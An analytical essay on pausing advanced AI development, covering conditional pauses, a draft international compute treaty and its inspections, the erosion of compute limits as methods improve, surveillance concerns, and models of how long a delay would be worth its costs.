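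*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimates that American companies are a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a company with a three-month lead stopped all capabilities work for six weeks while its nearest rival carried on at the same speed, it would lose about half of that lead, but it would keep most of its lead over Chinese developers. The company could probably accept these losses once, but not every year.

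In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues against unilateral pauses. He says that safety work takes money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders stopped, he argues, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks to stay ahead. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. His objection is strong against a company that stops and stays stopped, but weaker against Irving's version, because the company restarts before it has lost its whole lead. A failed attempt would still use up part of the lead that the company could have used for safety work later.

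A half-measure by a rival could produce the ambiguous evidence that Irving worries about. After the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that acting on it was harder. If a rival responded to one company's conditional pause by promising to slow down while it finished a training run already under way, the first company could reasonably treat that as either a step towards joining or a refusal. Because of this ambiguity, Irving does not think a company would necessarily find a conditional pause easier to agree to than an unconditional one.

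Lifland and his colleagues apply a similar idea to countries. They want the United States to halt before talks with China, partly to show that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The length of the pause would therefore depend largely on what the Chinese government decided.

A conditional pause is therefore a way of starting a longer one. It either ends within weeks or months because nobody else paused, or grows into an agreement that needs its own rules for when it ends. Someone judging such a proposal should ask what those rules would be, since the promise to resume applies only if the others refuse to pause.

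### Whether anyone would fail to restart

The pressures that make a long pause hard to keep also make it unlikely that humanity would give up advanced AI forever. Grace considers that risk low, because people would not forget a technology as valuable as its supporters believe AI to be. Barnett's comparison with tax havens supports her view, since some government would eventually break a pause if doing so could make its country richer than all the others combined.

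Barnett answers that remembering what AI is worth may not be enough, because governments that wanted it back could still be waiting for a proof of safety. He also thinks a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. People living under one might remember AI well but have no means of building it. Enforcement that strict would remove the pressure that Grace relies on, so her argument is least convincing for the pauses that governments enforce best. She is probably right about an ordinary treaty between rival states, which members can leave and outsiders can ignore.

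Her argument also leaves open whether development would restart by agreement or through a breach, and growing pressure between countries makes a breach more likely. Supporters therefore can't reassure people who worry about overhang that a pause will never end and also reassure people who worry about losing AI's benefits that the same pause surely will.

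## Judging what it would take to enforce a pause for decades

Governments that keep to a pause must still enforce it, and enforcement takes more work every year even if the rules stay the same. AI methods keep improving, so a compute limit that prevents a dangerous model today may allow an equally dangerous one in a few years.

### What a fixed limit allows as methods improve

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two years to do that much training. The table starts with a model that needs exactly 10²⁴ FLOP to train today and assumes, as the draft does, that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year.

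| Years after the limit takes effect | Training compute for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 32 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days | 48 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 18 minutes | 5 hours |

The last row is an extrapolation, and progress might slow by itself within ten years. But the limit would become much less effective well before then. Under the draft, runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A model that takes just enough compute to be prohibited today could be trained below that threshold in a little over four years if methods kept improving at the usual rate.

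Governments can respond by lowering the limit. The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. A lower limit keeps dangerous capabilities out of reach but brings more equipment under the rules, and small clusters of chips are harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect finding one to become quite difficult below 100. A secret project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years of ordinary progress in methods and about 140 after six, even if chips did not improve.

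Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### Barnett's arithmetic, then and now

Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in 2023 by imagining an international ban that made computer hardware ten times as expensive. The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and 3.3 halvings undo a tenfold rise, so the increase would be gone in about 7 to 10 years. He also cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Together, the two trends would offset the tenfold price rise in about two years.

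Barnett also considered how far the cost of training could eventually fall. Carlsmith estimated that a computer doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second could probably match the human brain. Thirty years of learning is about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Barnett inferred that 10²⁴ FLOP might one day be enough to train human-level AI, and he put the price of that much compute at around $1 million in 2023. The draft treaty happens to set its threshold at the same number, so a run just under the threshold, which inspectors could approve, might one day produce human-level AI. The brain is evidence that such efficient methods can exist, but not that anyone will find them within decades.

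Newer estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Some are of the cost of training a model and others are of the cost of running it, and people easily confuse the two. The training cost determines who can build a model, while the running cost determines how many people can use it and how much.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). Their data end in 2023. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes this as six times faster than the fall in the price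 of compute. If that compares yearly rates of decline, the price of compute halves about every 20 months.

| Trends that continue | Time to undo a tenfold rise in chip prices |
|---|---|
| Barnett's 2023 figures, cheaper chips only | 7 to 10 years |
| Barnett's 2023 figures, cheaper chips and better methods | About 2 years |
| Epoch's figures, cheaper chips only | A little over 5 years |
| Epoch's figures for training, cheaper chips and better methods | About a year and a half |
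| Epoch's figures for running a model | About 11 months |

The confidence interval for methods gives a training figure of 13 to 27 months, which includes Barnett's two years. His conclusion therefore still holds after the update, and making chips expensive could not sustain a pause for decades.

A pause would probably slow the fall in running costs. In Roodman and Bye's example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That saving came from using a newer model, and a pause would limit which new models companies could train. Running costs still matter for enforcement because existing models can help with research that a treaty forbids. If the 13-fold yearly fall continued, running AI researchers for a project that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

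### What the draft treaty would control

Because a price barrier would fail so quickly, governments would have to control who has chips, what they use them for and which methods researchers develop. The draft treaty would control all three.

The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. They could use only methods from an approved list. Because many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, and anyone can download some of them, the draft would allow their continued use but prohibit further training on them above 10²³ FLOP.

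Within 120 days, each member would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility it had declared to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Officials would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. The United States and China could also agree to cap annual production of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile many chips and then leave the treaty.

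The research restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

### How inspectors would check

Inspectors could monitor declared data centres continuously, with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also repeat some of the work an operator had reported to check that the report was accurate. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch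 the chips off.

Much of what enforcing a pause would require is familiar from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras. This system affects the people who run nuclear plants and almost no one else, which is good evidence that governments can inspect large sites without watching whole populations.

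To find undeclared sites, members would rely on their intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom they would offer asylum. They could also request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows less foreign access to facilities that matter for national security, where a secret state project would be easiest to hide. Detecting cheating by the two countries most able to do it would therefore depend largely on how well they could spy on each other.

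Chips can also disappear after they leave the factory. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that would buy nearly 100,000 H100s. Inspectors could easily find that many chips if a single buyer put them all in one data centre, but not if buyers scattered them. In one respect, American export controls are harder to enforce than the treaty would be, because China never agreed to them. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would be expected to help stop the smugglers, but that would help little if the buyer was a secret project of their own government.

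The draft's checks mostly distinguish training models from running them. That is less adequate than it was in 2025, because existing models now do part of the leading laboratories' research. Inspectors would also have to know what people were asking models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that such controls would be more invasive. An inspector who reads people's requests to an AI system learns far more about them than one who measures a building's electricity use.

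### Why research is the hardest part to monitor

Carlsmith thinks monitoring compute could sustain a pause for at least a few years and perhaps much longer. He doubts it could do so for decades, mainly because governments would struggle to stop one another's research on algorithms.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. If the leading developer stops and a secret project with a tenth of its compute keeps improving its methods at that rate, the project catches up in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it needs about four and a half years. A pause would probably lengthen these times, because researchers would have less money and fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could shorten them.

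Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within a single country. Governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and a serious legal threat deters most people. Enforcement between rival countries is much harder. The United States might be confident that China was not building a large data centre, and could threaten to attack any it found, but a small team working on algorithms in a government building would be almost impossible to detect by satellite. The Soviet Union joined the convention banning biological weapons and was then able to run a huge secret weapons programme for years, because the convention had no effective way to check compliance.

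Carlsmith points out that even if a treaty on compute worked, each government might assume that the other was still improving its algorithms in secret, and do the same. Both would then have better methods ready if the treaty failed, even though neither had trained an illegal model.

Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, much as Western governments found peaceful jobs for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. That seems manageable for the technical staff of the top AI companies, which they put at about 5,000 people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the longer a pause lasted, the more of them could make a dangerous contribution, because they would need less equipment to test an idea.

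Developers whose training runs are monitored would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in their code would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. But a secret project would not submit its code, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out such projects with high confidence much more frightening than monitoring chips.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

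In 2023, Barnett argued that a pause of more than a few decades would need a global police state, although he called that conclusion uncertain. Researchers improve algorithms largely through small experiments, and they publish many of their ideas online. He reasoned that stopping both everywhere would take monitoring on an unprecedented scale and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech.

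He took his idea of such a state from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay by philosopher Nick Bostrom about what a civilisation would have to do if it invented a technology that let small groups cause mass destruction cheaply. In one scene, everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Software interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police.

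Whether this scene applies to AI depends on how much equipment a dangerous training run needs. As long as a run needs thousands of chips, governments can watch a limited number of large buildings. If a hundred chips were enough, the police would have to search for something closer to an illegal drug laboratory. Governments would need to know what everyone was doing with their home computers only if one of those were enough. Barnett is therefore describing the end of a process in which the equipment needed shrinks, and how fast it shrinks depends on how well governments restrain research.

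Nora Belrose, who also opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, thought governments were unlikely to achieve a global pause that met its supporters' goals. If they did, she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. She also expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power in countries outside the pause. The draft treaty makes each member responsible for its part in such an arrangement, whether it hosts the chips or the researchers, but it cannot bind countries that never joined.

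The same disagreement came up at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in November 2026, where, Constantin reports, Dan Hendrycks made his call for an indefinite pause. He said he used to favour narrower technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so a blunter measure was now necessary. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks has the better case for the first few years, because the largest training runs take place in data centres that governments can find. But he wants a pause with no end date, and Hodak's objection gets stronger as training methods improve.

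Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, told Barnett that he considered global totalitarianism extremely unlikely. He thought a pause would increase the risk only slightly, because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted tyranny. Barnett replied that totalitarian governments had been common and powerful in the twentieth century, and that about 26% of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies. He also thought an indefinite pause must be either oppressive or impossible to sustain, and that either was a reason against it.

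Stein-Perlman is probably right that few democracies would knowingly choose a police state to preserve a pause. But they might approach one gradually if officials lowered the compute limit every year and asked for slightly more surveillance each time. Autocratic governments might welcome the excuse to expand surveillance. His answer also creates a problem for supporters of a long pause, because if states would drop the pause rather than accept tyranny, it is not permanent and overhang still matters.

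Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak to justify a police state. Someone who puts the risk much higher could accept his whole account of enforcement and still favour a pause. Barnett warned that the damage from a pause might outlast it. East and West Germany had similar political cultures before the country was divided, and easterners still vote differently decades after reunification. Habits of suspicion learned under a strict pause could likewise persist after governments lifted it.

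### What a pause of ten or twenty years would need

A pause of a decade or two needs much less enforcement than a permanent one. The difference can be roughly estimated from the draft treaty, whose prohibited level is a hundred times its unmonitored level. Suppose governments want to keep a model that is at the prohibited level today from falling below the unmonitored level before the pause ends, without changing either limit. Methods could then improve at about two-fifths of their usual pace during a ten-year pause, a fifth during a twenty-year pause, and a twelfth during a fifty-year pause. A permanent pause would have to stop progress completely.

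Governments might slow research to two-fifths of its usual pace without much policing. Companies would have little reason to pay for better training methods they could not use, journals would stop publishing them, and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Slowing research to a twelfth of its usual pace would also require stopping small groups who work in private and need no funding, which would be hard to do without intrusive surveillance. These fractions depend on progress being smooth, and another discovery like the transformer would invalidate them.

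Supporters of a pause also point out that only a handful of firms make advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor the factories without involving the public. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret stock would shrink unless someone replaced the chips that wore out.

This is a strong reply for the first decade. It weakens later because China is building its own supply chain and better methods would let developers use older kinds of chips, which many more factories can make. Scher and colleagues suggest stopping all production of new AI chips if tracking them proved impossible. That would help, but people would gradually lose access to existing AI as the old chips wore out.

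Scher and colleagues also address the charge of authoritarianism. They concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, and propose limiting it through narrow legal authority and openness about its use. But they consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This comparison matters most to readers who think developers could control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that nobody could, in which case the danger without a pause is extinction rather than tyranny.

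### Who would control approved AI

A pause can concentrate power even if nobody spies on ordinary citizens. Carlsmith worries most about this when a plan lets some development continue, because someone has to approve it. He worries less about national regulators, since they don't have to own any AI.

Rival states have no neutral regulator they would trust with their methods, so the United States and China might merge their programmes into one joint project. Or one country might gain enough military power, perhaps with the help of AI, to impose limits on everyone else. In both cases, whoever decided whether development could continue would also control the most capable systems, and no independent developer could challenge them.

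The draft treaty already gives the United States and China a great deal of power. They could amend it for every member by agreeing between themselves, while other countries could only make recommendations. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. The technical body could also allow particular developers to exceed the 10²⁴ limit, which might give those developers stronger AI than anyone else could legally build. One of the draft's possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored project to develop AI, which is close to the centralised development that Carlsmith fears.

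Any member could also use force as a last resort against a state that seemed to be building superintelligence, including by attacking its data centres. The executive council would review such an attack, but its members decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft forbids using these attacks to seize territory or overthrow a government, but a powerful country could still exaggerate the evidence against a rival and destroy computing facilities the rival was using legally.

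Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and requiring them to work openly. Each additional body would make abuse harder but also give more people access to secrets that a covert project could use. He adds that unrestrained development may concentrate power too, and that a pause could give countries time to prepare better checks on that concentration. A pause that only prohibited development would not create a privileged developer, though the participating countries would still have to decide whom to inspect and when to attack.

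## Weighing the cost of a pause that lasts too long

Even a pause that governments can enforce does harm every year it lasts. People die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured, and the world stays exposed to dangers that it might have reduced, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI is the background risk. Whether a pause is worth this harm depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime and how much weight people who don't yet exist should get.

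### Why a small cut in risk can outweigh a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the group of galaxies around ours if humanity settled it. On his most cautious estimate, which assumes ordinary biological humans, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. Bostrom thought the possibility that humanity would never settle the galaxies mattered far more than these losses, even though they seem like a reason to hurry. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve.

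Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years loses 1% of that value, the same expected loss as an extra one-percentage-point chance of extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a 50-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by at least one in 20 million.

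The calculation compares lost time with avoided risk but leaves out the risks people face while they wait, so it does not show that humanity should wait millions of years. If threats other than AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, civilisation's chance of lasting even 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000.

Matthew Barnett doubted four assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion. One is that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one. If extra galaxies add less and less, the distant future no longer outweighs the interests of people alive today by so much. Another is that people can be replaced without moral loss, so it would not be bad if everyone died painlessly and a different civilisation carried on their work. Anyone who rejects this has to count deaths during a pause as a separate cost.

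The third assumption is that a delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation would be. Barnett pointed out that people who fear AI often describe human values as fragile. If so, a million years of cultural and biological evolution could destroy those values too. This is a good objection to a pause that long, but it is weak against a twenty-year pause.

The fourth assumption is that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Bostrom allowed for some discounting of the future, but even at 1% a year, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year rather than 10 million. A pause that lowered the risk by three points in its first year would still be worth the delay. Barnett's objections therefore weaken the case for a pause of centuries much more than the case for a pause of a few years.

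Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. He thought people who hold this view should emphasize speed more, because people alive today can benefit from a better future only if it arrives before they die.

### Counting only people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this second view into a series of models. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. The patient could die in surgery, but waiting is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day from ageing, disease and other causes.

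In his simplest model, the average person lives another 40 years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Building superintelligence immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. This threshold depends heavily on the lifespan assumed, and would fall to 33% if success gave people only 60 years.

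The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A pause offers a third choice, which is to build it later and more safely. In Bostrom's timing model, the chance that AI kills everyone starts at *p* and falls continuously at a yearly rate *r* as safety research advances. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before superintelligence (2.5%) and *m*₁ after it (0.07%). The delay that gives people alive today the longest average life is:

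*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks and rates of safety progress. Progress of 10% a year means a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, so a 20% risk falls to 18% in the first year.

| Starting chance that AI kills everyone | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
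|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |
| *Risk remaining after the best delay* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1.0%* |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, researchers finish most of the work within a year or two, and if it hardly improves, people grow old and die during the delay for very little gain in safety.

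According to the last row of the model's results, if the risk falls by 10% a year, people alive today live longest on average when developers go ahead once the chance of killing everyone is down to 19%. Another year of research would lower that chance by slightly less than two percentage points, which is too little to make up for the people who would die during that year.

These results are very sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years the average person has left. Carlsmith suspects this is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If risk falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 11 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9 years to 20 for a starting risk of 50%. The right rate probably lies between the two, because the people alive today will die at a higher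 rate as they get older. For a pause of only a few years, Carlsmith's figure is more accurate.

Bostrom also varies his other assumptions, and the general pattern holds. If people care less about years in the far future, the gain from a very long life shrinks and the best delay gets longer. With his discount rate of 3% a year, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 2.6 years instead of 8 months. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also lengthens the delay somewhat. The delay gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

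### Whether the pause should come now or later

The timing of a pause matters because researchers do not make progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress while they can study only weaker systems. Once developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but have not yet released it, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Fast progress might continue for about another year, and would then slow as researchers ran out of easier problems.

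In most versions of this model, people alive today do best if developers pause for a few months or years at that late stage. In several versions they also gain if developers reach that stage sooner. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An indefinite halt to training larger models would do nearly the reverse, because it would begin before the most useful system existed and could continue long after research on weaker systems had slowed.

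This plan requires developers to recognise the right moment to stop and be able to do so. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023, when discussing similar plans, that developers might not know when they were about to build dangerous AI. Amodei's estimates suggest they might also have only a few months' lead over rivals. Someone who doubts that developers could stop at the last moment has a reason to want an earlier pause, even if it produces less safety research per month.

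Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous a new system is and keeps testing it as research continues. The best plan is then to release the system quickly if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This favours a pause that ends when a condition is met over one that ends on a fixed date, provided the people in charge let the test results decide. The tests in the model usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so passing them is far from proof of safety.

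### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

Critics object to the whole approach of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it anyway as support for moving faster. Counting the remaining years of people alive today also leaves out their wishes for their children to have good lives and for the world to continue after them.

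In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies produces the same average lifespan as a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second outcome, which suggests that average lifespan is a poor guide to which risks people should take together.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and was examining one part of a more complicated position. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he had planned a second analysis based on reducing existential risk, but set it aside because the text was already long. The paper therefore supports only the claim that delay has a serious downside for people now alive, which is narrower than the conclusion its critics fear. Someone who also cares about future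 generations should accept a longer delay than the table gives.

### When another year of delay stops paying

Carlsmith offers a simpler test for both present people and civilisation as a whole. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the background risk for that year. He sets the background risk at the 0.75% yearly death rate for individuals and, for civilisation, at a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, or about 10% over a century. The test assumes that safe superintelligence would remove all of the background risk and that the pause has no other side effects.

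This example uses invented figures for safety progress. Suppose a pause lowers the risk from AI by 3 percentage points in its first year and by half as much in each following year. The last two columns show each year's gain minus the background risk.

| Year of the pause | Fall in AI risk that year | Net gain for people alive now | Net gain for civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 points | +2.25 | +2.90 |
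| 2 | 1.50 | +0.75 | +1.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.38 | −0.38 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 0.19 | −0.56 | +0.09 |
| 6 | 0.09 | −0.66 | −0.01 |

Each additional year of delay does more good than harm through about year 3 for people alive now and through year 5 for civilisation, and more harm than good after that.

A pause that overruns these dates can still be better than no pause, because its early years reduce AI risk so much. In the example, the total reduction approaches but never exceeds 6 points. For people alive now, accumulated deaths cancel that gain after about 8 years, while for civilisation the background risk takes about 60 years to cancel it. If this pause lasted twenty years instead of five, it would still leave civilisation about 4 points safer than no pause would, but people alive now would be about 9 points worse off. The harm from an overlong pause therefore depends mainly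 on how much future generations count.

Carlsmith gives future generations a great deal of weight. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years and perhaps much longer, though he is less sure that delay would remain worthwhile for decades. Real governments answer mainly to people alive today, so they may want to resume earlier. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. It also reached the worrying conclusion that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A new technique could lead a selfish developer to go ahead too early if it lowers the danger enough to satisfy them but not someone acting for humanity.

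### What would lengthen or shorten the delay

The example depends most on how quickly safety research runs into diminishing returns. If each year's gain were 80% of the previous year's instead of half, delay would be worthwhile through year 7 for people alive now and through year 16 for civilisation. If the first year brought only 1 point, perhaps because the pause stopped researchers from studying large models, delay would be worthwhile through year 1 for people alive now and through year 4 for civilisation.

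The delay worth accepting is also shorter when the starting risk is low. Suppose the total risk from AI is 1% and halves every year. The first year of a pause then lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is less than the 0.75% of people who die in that year. In this case, delay is never worthwhile for people alive now, though it is worthwhile for civilisation through year 3. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who say it would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk would fall.

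The background risk could also rise during a pause. Carlsmith worries that AI will help more people make biological weapons, and that defences may not improve fast enough. If the risk to civilisation tripled to 0.3% a year, delay in the main example would be worthwhile through year 4 instead of year 5. He notes that if weaker AI systems spread this danger, that is a reason to pause before they exist. But superintelligence might not remove the other threats, and the years after it arrives could still be dangerous. If it only halved both background risks, delay would be worthwhile through year 4 for people alive now and year 6 for civilisation.

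Better medicine would greatly reduce the risk of dying during a pause. In an example from Bostrom, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They would then be less likely to die during a fifty-year wait than people now are during a ten-year one. Rules that allow narrow medical AI during a pause could therefore make a longer pause worthwhile. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world.

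The examples so far count only the chance that AI escapes human control. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks other problems are likely to need a pause of several decades. One is how to treat AI systems that might be conscious, which could depend on understanding consciousness much better than anyone does today. Others are the concentration of power and AI-powered manipulation. If a pause reduced these dangers too, each year of it would do more good than Carlsmith's test counts. But philosophical progress is even harder to predict than progress in alignment, and a government could keep extending the pause by saying it needed another decade.

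People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years with little risk of dying, but most 85-year-olds cannot. Bostrom argues that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer superintelligence to come sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off, the best delay is even shorter.

### Whether never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe

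With a permanent pause, humanity would lose the benefits of superintelligence entirely instead of receiving them later. That loss could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2003 definition if it permanently and drastically reduced what humanity could achieve. wolajacy considers a permanent pause worse than a moderate existential risk, arguing that everyone will die if nobody builds superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build it would be a serious mistake, though he doubts that such a decision could last.

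For people now alive, the claim depends on whether medicine could greatly extend their lives without superintelligence, and for humanity as a whole, on whether there is another way to a good long-term future. If people without superintelligence could still settle other star systems, but took 5,000 years longer to do it, the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that the delay would hardly matter compared with the risks they faced on the way.

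Those risks would eventually add up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe passes 20% after about 220 years. A permanent pause that avoided a 20% risk from AI would by then have exposed civilisation to an equal risk from other causes, unless people had found ways to reduce it.

Barnett describes one way a pause could become permanent. If a world government kept it in place for centuries, people might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. An outside shock could eventually kill everyone, or humans could evolve into a different species, before anyone resumed development. He doesn't find this particularly plausible, but he thinks it should trouble people who support a pause for the sake of the long-term future.

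Bostrom suggests that a pause could last too long without anyone changing their values. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A government could likewise postpone resuming each time the planned date arrived. Each generation of leaders could also have a selfish reason to wait. If most of them are neither very old nor very ill, they may prefer to leave the risk of launching superintelligence until later in their lives, and by then younger leaders with the same preference may have replaced them.

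Competition would probably prevent such endless postponement, because some company or country would go ahead. Bostrom therefore thinks a pause is most at risk of becoming permanent under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, which leaves nowhere for development to continue. He also thinks a ban is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence, and less likely if officials adopt it as a practical measure. The risk is lowest when the leading company pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up.

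Some supporters of a pause think it is very unlikely to be permanent. Elmore, in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, expects humanity to build human-level AI eventually unless another catastrophe sets civilisation back. Grace also thinks the risk of never restarting is low.

### How bad a future without superintelligence would be

In 2023 Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he expected the future to be "short and grim" if humanity never got advanced AI. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that within 100 years people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He thought engineered diseases were the most likely cause. If they didn't end civilisation, he expected economic stagnation, falling birth rates and increasingly oppressive or chaotic politics to wear it down over several generations.

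Alexander's 50% chance over a century is about 0.7% a year, seven times Carlsmith's background risk for civilisation. At that rate, delay in the main example would be worthwhile only through year 3. But the two numbers measure different things, because Alexander's includes severe decline as well as extinction. Venezuela's collapse has been terrible for its people, but recovery is possible, as it would not be after extinction.

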